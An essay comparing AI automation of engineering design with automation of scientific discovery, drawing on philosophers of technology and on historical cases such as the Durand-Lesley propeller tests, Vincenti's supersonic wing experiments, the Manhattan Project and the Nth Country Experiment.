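# Whether Automating Engineering with AI Differs from Automating Scientific Discovery

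## What separates engineering from scientific discovery

Engineering design means finding an artifact or process that will do a required job, using knowledge the designer takes as established. Scientific discovery means finding a law, theory, theorem or natural fact that nobody knew before. Laying out a bridge is design, and looking for an unknown particle is discovery. Both use mathematics and instruments, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over how fundamental the difference is.

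The question now matters in practice because AI systems can do parts of both kinds of work. Suppose that design from known laws is easier to automate than discovery, and that its results are easier to check. Then the dangers of automated engineering would come sooner but be easier to foresee, since anyone who knows the laws can work out roughly what others could build with them. The dangers of automated discovery would come later and be harder to foresee, because nobody can list the uses of a law that nobody has found. A government that believed this would first guard the designs that people can already calculate and leave discovery for later, so its safeguards would be in the wrong place if the belief were wrong.

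### Philosophers on the difference

A common view in the 1960s held that technology was merely applied science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Henryk Skolimowski and Herbert Simon both rejected this view, saying in almost identical terms that science concerns what is and technology concerns what is to be. Miller (2007), in *Putting Science to Work*, quotes Skolimowski as saying that "in technology we create a reality according to our design". Jarvie (1986), in *The social character of technological problems*, reports that Skolimowski also gave each activity a single aim, truth for science and efficiency for technology.

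Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, developed the idea at more length in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996; first published in 1969). He pairs science with analysis and engineering with synthesis, which means assembling things that have desired properties. An aeroplane obeys the law of gravity as strictly as a stone does, but explaining the aeroplane's shape also requires knowing that somebody wanted to fly. Simon therefore describes an artifact by its purpose, its makeup and the environment in which it has to perform.

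A designer starts with a purpose, which is useful for automation because anyone who can state that purpose precisely can score a candidate design against it. A scientist looking for an unknown law can require that it fit the data, but many wrong formulas fit the data too.

The philosopher Mario Bunge took a more moderate view. In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), he kept the old phrase "applied science" but gave it more content. He argued that technology rests on two types of theory. Substantive theories concern the things people act on and are largely applications of scientific theories, as the theory of flight applies fluid dynamics. Operative theories concern the action itself, such as how to distribute a fleet of aircraft over a set of routes. These come from applied research rather than from an existing science, but the people who build them work as scientists do, with models,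 idealisations and predictions that they compare with data.

Bunge also argued that a true law can justify a working rule, but a working rule can never justify a law. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* (Radder, 2019) retells the example of the telescope. Telescope makers rely heavily on geometrical optics, the theory that light travels in straight lines. That theory is false, and wave optics is closer to the truth, yet the telescope works, so its success is poor evidence for the theory. Similarly, an AI system that learns only from whether its designs work could become very good at design without bringing anyone closer to a true law.

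Radder doubts that the ranking fits what scientists do in practice. Physicists can derive few testable predictions from a basic theory such as quantum mechanics without adding approximations, rules of thumb and parameters fitted to other measurements, all shortcuts that Bunge had treated as typical of technology. Scientists also design and build their own apparatus, which takes practical skill. Radder concludes that science and technology differ only in degree.

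K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks that scientific inquiry and engineering design run in opposite directions, though he grants that they are mixed in practice. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* reprints the main passages from his book *Radical Abundance* (2013). In inquiry, information flows from matter to mind. Scientists use instruments to measure physical things, turn the measurements into concrete descriptions, and use those descriptions to form and test general theories. In design, information flows from mind to matter. Engineers develop an abstract concept into a detailed description, then use tools to shape material to match it. The same project or job can involve both. The Large Hadron Collider was an enormous engineering project built for scientific inquiry, while a chemical engineer who varies temperature and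 pressure to raise a yield makes inquiries every day for the sake of a design. Drexler's distinction therefore works best for classifying tasks, and works badly for people and projects because most of them do some of each.

One of Drexler's contrasts bears directly on automation. When several theories of the same thing look plausible, all but one must be wrong. When several designs look plausible, it is enough that one of them works. A worked example of Drexler's, which appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, shows how much this helps the designer. Take a machine with five subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Suppose that engineers have ten options for each, and that every option has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that all ten options for one subsystem fail is

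0.5^10 ≈ 0.001,

and the chance that every one of the five subsystems has at least one workable option is

(1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.995.

If each of five subsystems has only one design option, with a 50% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Adding enough options for each subsystem makes success nearly certain, whereas with ten equally plausible rival theories, each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being right.

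The calculation assumes that the options succeed or fail independently. If all ten motors depend on the same mistaken assumption about friction, they fail together, and having ten is no better than having one. The calculation also leaves out whether the parts work in combination. And somebody has to find out which options work. If each has an even chance of working, that takes about two tests per subsystem, or ten for the whole machine. Those tests take little effort if each is a calculation, but a great deal if each means building a prototype.

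"All but one must be wrong" is a fair description of fundamental theories, but it fits the everyday working models of science much less well. Radder cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who found laser physicists using at least six models of one effect, the natural broadening of spectral lines. The physicists did not regard the models as rivals, because each served its own kind of experiment.

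Drexler also points out that scientists and engineers treat error differently. Scientists want theories that make precise predictions because these are easy to refute, while engineers want a margin of safety. A beam that can carry twice its expected load will stand even if the calculation behind it was off by 30%, but physicists would reject a theory of gravity that was off by 0.03%. A design program can therefore use an approximate simulator in cases where a program searching for scientific laws could not.

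Design is still not a matter of deduction, and Miller gives a logical reason why. A typical law has the form "if A, then C", where A is a cause and C its effect. Anyone who knows the law and can bring about A can predict C. A designer knows the wanted effect C and needs to find an A that will produce it and that people can bring about, but A can't be deduced from the law and C. The designer could list the consequences of a theory until a suitable one turned up, but Miller dismisses this approach because almost all of them would be of no interest. The alternative is to guess. Miller calls the influence of science on technology "almost entirely negative", which makes sense if the main use of theory is to rule out bad guesses.

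Miller was thinking of human guessers. A computer can make millions of guesses and test each one by calculating forward from the proposed cause to its effect, which makes the one-way direction of laws an advantage. This test depends on the governing law, the general relation (such as Newton's laws) that determines how the thing being designed or studied behaves. Where engineers know the governing law and can calculate with it, a program can propose a design, compute how it would behave, discard it and propose another, without building any of them.

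### What engineers know besides laws

How much of engineering rests on known laws in this way? Walter Vincenti worked for years as an aeronautical engineer at the US government's aeronautics research agency before turning to history. For *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he studied five episodes from American aeronautics between 1908 and 1953, including a long series of wind-tunnel tests on propellers, and sorted the knowledge that designers use into six categories. The table lists them with examples from aircraft design.

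| Vincenti's category | Illustration | Do known laws supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental design concepts | How a fixed wing holds an aircraft up; the usual layout of wings and tail | No, someone has to invent them |
| Criteria and specifications | How hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick | No, this took pilots' opinions and measurements in flight |
| Theoretical tools | Ways of analysing the flow of air through a fixed region of space | Largely, though engineers had to put them into usable form |
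| Quantitative data | The strength of an alloy, the lift of one particular wing shape | In part; engineers measure what they cannot calculate |
| Practical considerations | Whether a worker can reach a rivet | No, this comes from experience |
| Design instrumentalities | The procedures, habits of thought and judgement that carry a designer through the job | No |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of Vincenti's six categories of engineering knowledge, theoretical tools and quantitative data, match Bunge's substantive theories. Vincenti held that the other four are prescriptive, meaning they concern what to do. Even in those four, the line between description and prescription is blurry. A statement of how a wing works is descriptive, and it becomes advice only when someone who wants to fly uses it.

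Vincenti's six categories of engineering knowledge may be too few. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025) call his list the most influential classification of the subject, but argue that it has no proper place for methods, the explicit procedures that engineers learn in training and use at work. Some methods are deterministic, such as a stress calculation that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Others are heuristic, such as a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a design could fail and rate how likely and how serious each would be. The quality of that analysis depends on who takes part.

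Software has carried out deterministic methods for decades. Heuristic methods are harder for an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as code, simulators or laboratory equipment. The agent can read the procedure, but it must also supply the judgement that the procedure leaves out. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people have through practice and cannot fully write down, is harder still. Vincenti gives the example of riveters working on the aluminium skins of aircraft, who developed a feel for how much pressure to apply that no drawing could convey.

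Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge: transfer from science, invention, theoretical engineering research, experimental engineering research, design practice, production and direct trial. Only transfer from science matches the popular picture, in which scientists find laws and engineers apply them. Theoretical and experimental engineering research make up engineering science, which uses scientific methods to serve design practice. Its results can be entirely new. Radder describes how nuclear fusion researchers confine their theories to plasmas in which the temperature multiplied by the containment time exceeds the minimum for a usable reactor. That minimum comes from an engineering goal, but the researchers still learn new plasma physics. Even a finished theory leaves much to do, since a fluid-dynamic model of lift, as Radder points out, is not enough to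 design and manufacture a real aeroplane.

Vincenti's narrow sample covers one industry, and mostly improvements to familiar kinds of aircraft, in decades when engineers calculated largely by hand. Computer simulation has since replaced some of the measuring, but it is less clear what could replace the pilots whose opinions settled how an aircraft should handle.

The book's argument about the effort of testing designs is more relevant to AI than its categories are. Vincenti describes engineers as varying designs and selecting among them without being able to foresee the outcome. The early French aircraft builders did little theoretical analysis, so they had to try each variation in flight. The Wright brothers used calculations and a wind tunnel to reject poor variations on the ground. Vincenti calls such substitutes for flight vicarious trials. Simulations are also vicarious trials, and an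 AI system could run more of them than any design office could. However, if the simulator leaves out an important effect, the system will find designs that work in simulation but may fail in practice.

### The steam engine before thermodynamics

Engineers have sometimes built working machines long before anyone knew the laws that govern them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The design owed something to earlier science. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had shown that air has weight and exerts pressure, and the French scientist Denis Papin had even demonstrated the engine's principle in the laboratory. But turning that demonstration into a practical engine took a separate kind of invention. Miller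 quotes the historian George Basalla, who thought that Papin lacked the interest and technical knowledge to do it, and that Newcomen had no inclination to study the vacuum for its own sake.

What nobody had in 1712 was a theory of heat and work. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Carnot began from the engines. By then they had been at work for more than a century, and Carnot asked how much work anyone could ever get from a given amount of heat. In modern terms the answer is that the fraction of heat an engine turns into work cannot exceed

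1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and surroundings at 20 °C (293 kelvin) the limit is about 21%. No amount of tinkering could have established that number, because a builder whose engine falls short never knows whether a better one is possible. It also shows the way to improvement, which is to make the steam hotter. So the engine gave scientists their question, and the law that they found gave later engineers a target.

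Critics of Bunge have cited the steam engine, mechanical clocks, water power and early metallurgy as evidence that technology can develop before the science that explains it. Radder replies on Bunge's behalf that many of these cases date from the eighteenth century or earlier, so they may only restrict the account to modern technology. This is a fair defence of Bunge's definition, but it leaves open how often modern engineers also build things that their theories can't yet explain.

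### A simple thesis and four questions

Comparing the two kinds of automation requires a few more terms. A capability profile describes which tasks a system does well, which it does badly, and what limits it. A risk profile describes which harms a kind of automation could cause, how suddenly, through whom, and what could stop them. A checker is anything used to decide whether a candidate design, theory or proof is right, such as a simulator, an experiment, a proof-checking program or a human reviewer.

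There is a decent case for the simple thesis that engineering will be automated first, is easy to check and brings foreseeable risks, while discovery will be automated late, is hard to check and brings surprises. A design problem has a stated goal, and there are often laws that let a program test its guesses by calculation. One working design is enough, and a safety margin absorbs small errors. Discovery requires research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and the final test of a theory about nature is an experiment that someone must carry out. Drexler writes that for engineers, by contrast, "the fewer experiments, the better".

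The thesis also leads to two threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about and where someone could prevent it. In the engineering model, a person with a harmful aim asks an AI system for a design based on textbook physics. Defenders can list such designs beforehand and control the materials or watch for purchases. In the discovery model, an AI system finds something nobody had listed, so defenders begin their work after the discovery.

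The thesis is open to doubt, however, because ease of checking may depend much more on the particular problem than on whether the work is engineering or discovery. A proof program can check a new theorem, which counts as discovery, in minutes, while a new aircraft needs months of flight tests. Work that is easy to check can also be dangerous, as with a weapon whose tests show that it works.

Four questions, put to one case after another, bring such differences out:

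1. Did people know the governing laws, and could they calculate with them?
2. What is the checker, and what does one check cost?
3. How many physical trials did the work take?
4. What stands between the result and harm?

The question about laws has two parts because people can know a law and still be unable to solve its equations for the case at hand. The question about trials is separate from the one about the checker because a faster computer shortens a calculation but not the time a casting takes to cool. A result can be hard to use for harm because doing so takes materials, money or skilled workers, or because secrecy or law restricts it, but some results face almost none of these barriers.

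When Newcomen built his steam engine, people knew about atmospheric pressure but not the laws of heat, and no one could have calculated how the engine would perform. Testing a design meant building or altering an engine to see whether it lifted water, and each test cost as much as that work. An engine was the size of a house and required a mine owner's money, a foundry and a steady supply of coal, so any harm from steam power could spread no faster than people could build engines.

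## Aircraft propellers designed before theory could predict them

Steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone knew the laws of heat. Aircraft propellers posed a different problem, because physicists had the laws but could not calculate with them. By the middle of the nineteenth century Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had found equations for the motion of fluids with internal friction, such as air and water. For air at low speed the main one is

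ρ(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u,

where u is the velocity of the air at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity, a measure of the friction. This is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air, with mass times acceleration on the left and the forces of pressure and friction on the right. The trouble comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. Because of that term, nobody can work out a complicated flow by adding up simple ones, and for a twisted, spinning blade a solution by hand was hopeless.

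According to *1903 Wright Propellers*, the Wright brothers were astonished to find that propeller design had no scientific basis. Theory had improved by the 1920s, but Robert (1924), in *Methods of Experimentation with Models and Utilization of Results*, reported that calculated lift still differed from measured lift by 20 to 25%, even for simple wing shapes in the easiest kind of flow. Theorists could calculate only part of the drag, and designers still had to experiment.

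### Forty-eight wooden propellers

In 1917 William Durand and Everett Lesley began testing model propellers for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in a new wind tunnel at Stanford University. These are the propeller tests in Vincenti's book. Durand and Lesley used parameter variation, in which the engineer picks the quantities that define a shape, changes them in a regular pattern and measures how each version performs. The method requires no theory of why one shape performs better than another.

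Durand (1918), in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, chose five variables.

| Variable | Values tested |
| --- | --- |
| Pitch divided by diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, varying |
| Mean blade width divided by radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Blade outline | nearly straight, curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | flat, hollowed |

Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air like a screw through wood. Combining all the values of the five variables gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models. Ten values of each variable would have given 100,000, and somebody had to carve every propeller by hand from sugar pine, using templates, and then varnish it.

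Each model propeller was three feet across. A fan drew air past it at a roughly steady 30 or 40 miles per hour while a motor turned it at a series of speeds. A balance measured the thrust to about a hundredth of a pound. The torque, or turning force, twisted a coiled spring in the drive shaft, and the operator measured the twist by moving an electrical contact until a telephone receiver clicked. Before and after each test, the experimenters replaced the propeller with a dummy hub so they could subtract the friction of the machinery.

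Designers needed results for propellers of other sizes, so Durand plotted dimensionless coefficients against what engineers now call the advance ratio,

J = V/(nD),

where V is the forward speed, n the number of revolutions per second and D the diameter. J is the number of diameters that the propeller moves forward in one turn. Two propellers of the same shape running at the same J meet the air at the same angles. To a good approximation their thrust T and torque Q then follow

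T = t ρV²D² and Q = q ρV²D³,

with the same coefficients t and q for both. Four similar propellers, from 30 to 48 inches across, gave nearly the same coefficients, which supported the approximation over that modest range. Efficiency is the useful power divided by the power that the shaft delivers:

η = TV/(2πnQ) = tJ/(2πq).

One of Durand's examples, converted here to metric units, shows how a designer could use the curves. A propeller 8 feet (2.44 m) across, with the shape of model No. 1, turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour (32.2 m/s), so J = 32.2/(20 × 2.44) = 0.66. At that value, the curves for model No. 1 give t ≈ 0.221 and q ≈ 0.0312. At 3,000 feet, where air has a density of about 1.14 kg/m³, the thrust is about 1,550 newtons and the torque about 535 newton-metres. The engine has to supply 67 kilowatts, of which 50 go into moving the aircraft, an efficiency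 of 74%.

Designers more often knew the engine's power and speed and needed the diameter, which appears in both J and the coefficients. Durand drew logarithmic charts that let them work it out with a ruler and pencil.

The 74% was slightly wrong. While testing 16 more models in 1918, Lesley noticed that friction in the machinery drifted over time, so he retested all the earlier propellers. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* (Durand and Lesley, 1919) reported that some of the maximum efficiencies had been off by 1 to 3%. For model No. 1, the new figure was 75.2% at J = 0.65, about a point higher than in the example. Robert describes an error in France, where the measured drag of a wing model fell by 15% in a month because the wires holding it had rusted slightly, and rusty wire had less drag than polished wire. A written procedure alone would not have been enough for anyone to run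 these tests well.

By 1926 Durand and Lesley had tested 125 propellers. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, puts the NACA contract at $4,000 and says aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plots the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Under flight conditions the points fall on a straight line, whose slope depends mainly on blade width and whose position depends mainly on pitch. Nobody had known this general relation before, though it describes propellers of a familiar type rather than air in general.

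### The models against flight and against theory

A catalogue of models is useful only if full-size propellers behave the same way. In the summer of 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers, each about eight feet across, in flight on a Vought VE-7 aeroplane, while Durand tested scale models at Stanford in front of a model of the same aircraft. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found that the efficiencies agreed closely, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10% higher in flight.

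The flight measurements were rough. Lesley had no instrument for measuring thrust in flight, so he calculated it from the aircraft's drag in glides and its angle of climb. A half-degree error in that angle could change the calculated thrust by as much as 4%. The engine also lost about 3.5% of its power between the calibrations before and after the flights. Durand and Lesley still thought the gap was too consistent to be accidental, although a few later model tests suggested that part of it might disappear.

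Durand and Lesley also compared their models with the best-known theory of the time, which treats a propeller blade as a row of small wings. For 80 models, they took five cross-sections of each blade and had the California Institute of Technology measure the lift and drag of wings with those sections. They then added up the forces along the blade. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, they report that the calculated power differed from the measured power by 7.6% on average, and the efficiency by 3.2 percentage points. Of 300 calculated power values in the normal working range, 153 were too low and 147 too high.

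Durand and Lesley tested the theory in its simplest form. They left out corrections for effects such as the air speeding up before it reaches the blades, because nobody could yet calculate them reliably. They had hoped the errors would follow a pattern that designers could allow for, but the errors were too irregular.

The models were more useful to a designer than the theory, although the theory's average error of 7.6% was similar to the 6 to 10% gap between models and flight. The models erred in the same direction for all five propellers, so a designer could add about 8% to the thrust and power and be nearly right. No such correction would have worked for the theory. The theory also depended on a wind tunnel, because its lift and drag figures were measured rather than derived from the Navier-Stokes equations.

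The results could help anyone who built aircraft, including bombers. The government printed them for sale, and the 1926 report cost 15 cents. But a good propeller only made an existing aircraft somewhat better, and a country that wanted to do harm with it still needed engines, factories and pilots.

### Vincenti's triangular wings

Vincenti encountered the gap between law and calculation in his own research, which he describes in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001). From 1946 to 1948 he ran a supersonic wind tunnel at NACA's Ames laboratory in California. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had just calculated the drag of triangular wings at supersonic speed. To make the equations solvable, Puckett assumed that air has no friction and that the wing disturbs it only slightly.

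The wings had a sharp ridge where they were thickest. Puckett's calculations showed that moving the ridge forward could greatly reduce the pressure drag, which is the drag caused by air pressing on the surface. In a supersonic stream, a disturbance spreads only inside a cone that trails behind it. If the ridge is swept back more sharply than the cone's edge, air flows around it much as it would at subsonic speed. The pressure then rises again over the rear of the wing and pushes the wing forward, cancelling some of the drag.

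Vincenti's group built two such wings, the first with its ridge 50% of the way back and the second with its ridge 20% of the way back. At 1.53 times the speed of sound, the calculated pressure-drag coefficient was 0.0092 for the first wing and 0.0054 for the second, about 40% lower. In the wind tunnel, however, the second wing had slightly more total drag than the first.

*Comparison Between Theory and Experiment for Wings at Supersonic Speeds* (Vincenti, 1950) describes how the group looked for the cause. They repeated the tests and got the same result. They estimated the effect of the body that held the wing and found it too small to be the cause. That left friction, which acts in the boundary layer, a thin layer of air next to the surface. Air in this layer can flow smoothly (laminar) or churn (turbulent), and turbulent flow causes much more friction. The group therefore calculated each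 wing's total drag twice, once with a fully laminar layer and once with a fully turbulent one. The measured drag of the mid-ridge wing was halfway between the two figures, while that of the forward-ridge wing was slightly above the turbulent figure.

To find out where the air was turbulent, they borrowed a method that W. E. Gray had developed in Britain for lower speeds. Adapting it took about a month. They sprayed each wing with black lacquer, coated it with a mostly glycerin liquid that dried faster under turbulent air, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Then they took the wing out, dusted it with talcum powder and blew on it, and the powder stuck only where the surface was still wet. Laminar flow had covered about three quarters of the mid-ridge wing but only about a quarter of the other.

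The cause was the same rise in pressure that had made Puckett's design attractive. A boundary layer tends to stay laminar where the pressure falls along the flow and to become turbulent where it rises. With the ridge forward, the pressure rose over most of the wing, and the extra friction cancelled the reduction in pressure drag.

The powder is strong evidence for this explanation, though the supporting body disturbed the flow too much for the group to check the total drag exactly. Vincenti concludes that Puckett's result did not hold in practice, which may be too sweeping. The models had a span of only six inches, and on a full-size wing the layer usually becomes turbulent much nearer the front. Both designs might then have had similar friction, and some of Puckett's reduction in drag could have returned.

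The same kind of theory predicted lift well, matching the measurements almost exactly for several unswept wings and coming within about 10% for swept-back ones. It failed on drag because drag depends heavily on friction, which Puckett had left out. A computer program searching for the wing with the least drag using only Puckett's theory would have moved the ridge forward and reported a large improvement.

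### How much testing simulation has replaced

In both cases, engineers knew the governing law but could not calculate what they needed from it, so they ran experiments. Scientists often have to do the same. Paul Dirac said in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry but that the equations were too complicated to solve, and chemists kept relying on experiments. The engineers differ from scientists in how they choose what to measure. Durand tested propeller shapes that somebody might want to fly. Vincenti calls such work engineering science, and quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi as saying that it would "lose all interest" if the device it served stopped being useful.

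Computers can now solve the full equations for small, slow flows. The difficulty with large, fast ones is that turbulence contains eddies of many sizes, and the calculation has to follow the smallest. How small they get depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = ρVL/μ,

where L is a length such as the distance from the front of the wing to the back. A common estimate is that the number of points in the calculation grows as Re^(9/4). Vincenti's models had a Reynolds number of 0.75 million, and an airliner's wing can easily reach 30 million, which is 40 times as high. The larger wing therefore needs about 40^(9/4) ≈ 4,000 times as many points, and more time steps as well.

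Aircraft designers therefore mostly solve simplified equations in which a turbulence model replaces the eddies. Researchers fitted the constants in these models to experiments, so a modern simulator has decades of wind-tunnel results built into it. Engineers also have methods for estimating where a boundary layer will become turbulent, which could probably have revealed the problem with Puckett's wing before anyone built it. But these methods also rely on thresholds set by experiment, and the right threshold depends on how rough the surface is and how steady the air is.

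For ordinary cruising flight, engineers now use simulation for most of the work that Durand and Lesley did by carving. A design team can compare thousands of shapes on a computer and build only a few. The calculations are much less reliable near a stall, when the air separates from the wing, or when ice has changed the wing's shape. US and European rules still require airliner makers to demonstrate stalls in flight.

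A simulator also calculates the behaviour of the propeller as drawn, which may differ in shape from the one that flies. When Lesley measured the five full-size propellers again after the 1924 flights, one had a pitch of 5 feet 0.4 inches instead of the 5 feet 1.2 inches specified in the drawing.

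## Nuclear fission and the atomic bomb

Unlike Durand and Lesley, who compared propellers knowing what a good one had to do, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found something they were not looking for. In December 1938 they were bombarding uranium with neutrons, uncharged particles found in the nuclei of atoms, and expected to make elements of about the same weight, such as radium. Their chemical tests showed barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas their former colleague Lise Meitner, whom the Nazis had driven into exile in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch called fission.

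Nobody had predicted this. Physicists had quantum mechanics and relativity, but could not use them to calculate what such a large nucleus would do. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in 1934 and almost certainly split it without noticing. Once Meitner and Frisch had the idea, they needed only a short calculation to find the energy released. The fragments weigh less in total than the original nucleus, by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. By E = mc², that difference is equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts. Burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts, so fission releases some 50 million times as much energy per atom.

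One atom's energy is still far too small to matter unless the reaction spreads. Suppose that each fission releases neutrons, and that on average k of them go on to split another nucleus. After n rounds there are

kⁿ

fissions for every one at the start. With k = 0.9 the reaction dies out, and with k = 1.1 it has grown about 14,000-fold after 100 rounds. Everything therefore depended on how many neutrons a fission releases.

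Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, set out to test whether fission releases neutrons. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he got a three-month guest post at Columbia University in New York and paid for the research with borrowed money. By March 1939, his experiment, Fermi's on another floor of the same building, and a third in Paris had all shown that fission releases neutrons, probably about two each time.

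### What the bomb cost

Four people made the discovery with apparatus that fits on one table. Work on the bomb started slowly, and the historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes how little interest the US armed services showed at first. Serious work began only in June 1940, under the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who commissioned three committees of the National Academy of Sciences before asking for a large programme. President Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941. The Manhattan Project began on 13 August 1942, and Fermi's group in Chicago achieved a chain reaction that December. The first test explosion was on 16 July 1945, less than three years after the project began and about six and a half years after the Berlin experiments.

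At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars according to the National Park Service. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending through the end of 1945.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
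| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, took 84% of the Manhattan Project's money, 21 times as much as Los Alamos. This was partly because nobody knew which way of producing the material would work. Oak Ridge alone had three plants, each using a different method, and two of them cost around $500 million each. Hanford made a different material, plutonium. This is an example of what Drexler argues for, having several options for each subsystem, but only a large state could have paid for it.

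A shortage of fissile material also limited the number of trials. Dennis writes that after a year of production, the United States had enough enriched uranium for one bomb and could not expect enough for another until January 1946. The military therefore used that bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the type. The plutonium bomb had one full test. Los Alamos ran many smaller experiments on parts of the weapons, but far fewer full trials than Durand and Lesley, who tested 125 propellers. The project produced four bombs at an average cost of about $5 billion each in 1996 dollars.

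### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard had worried about secrecy since before fission was discovered. In 1935, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists disliked the idea and thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

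When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi, who had just emigrated there, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of the Paris group, that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

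The Columbia physicists, who had found the same thing, agreed to delay their own papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a complete scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The scheme had more support than anyone in Paris knew. Two prominent British physicists backed it, another American group promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The organisers had also enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

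Joliot refused. He believed in open science, expected somebody else to publish anyway, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing. A news report had also given the false impression that an American group had already announced the key result. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to two of their government's ministries. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

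Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but did so when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a sensitive result without realising its military importance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Within weeks, without any government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

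Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, because Germany had other reasons not to attempt a project on the American scale. The secrecy was also itself a clue to Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

By the spring of 1939 it was too late to hide fission itself, because any well-equipped laboratory could reproduce it. In 1940, after the fall of France had made most physicists willing to try secrecy, they managed to hide a handful of difficult measurements. Their rivals also needed years to turn a result into a weapon, so a delay of months was useful. The same delay might be much less useful for a new attack on encryption, which someone could use as soon as they had a computer and the method.

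### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s much of the relevant physics was public, and American officials worried about which country would build the bomb next. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to talk about an unknown "Nth country". The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, decided to test whether such a country could design a weapon without access to classified information.

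In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to rely on unclassified sources. They communicated with their overseers only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment, reports that the laboratory had planned for the work to take one year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and presented the design for a hypothetical test in April 1967.

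Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them afterwards that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Nobody built the weapon, and the design was checked only by the judgement of experienced designers. Most of their reasoning is still secret, so outsiders can't assess how close the design was to something a workshop could have made to work.

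Frank put the designers in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the designers knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research to draw on. However, they probably did not need the full three years, because they could have designed another type of weapon much sooner but chose one they found more interesting.

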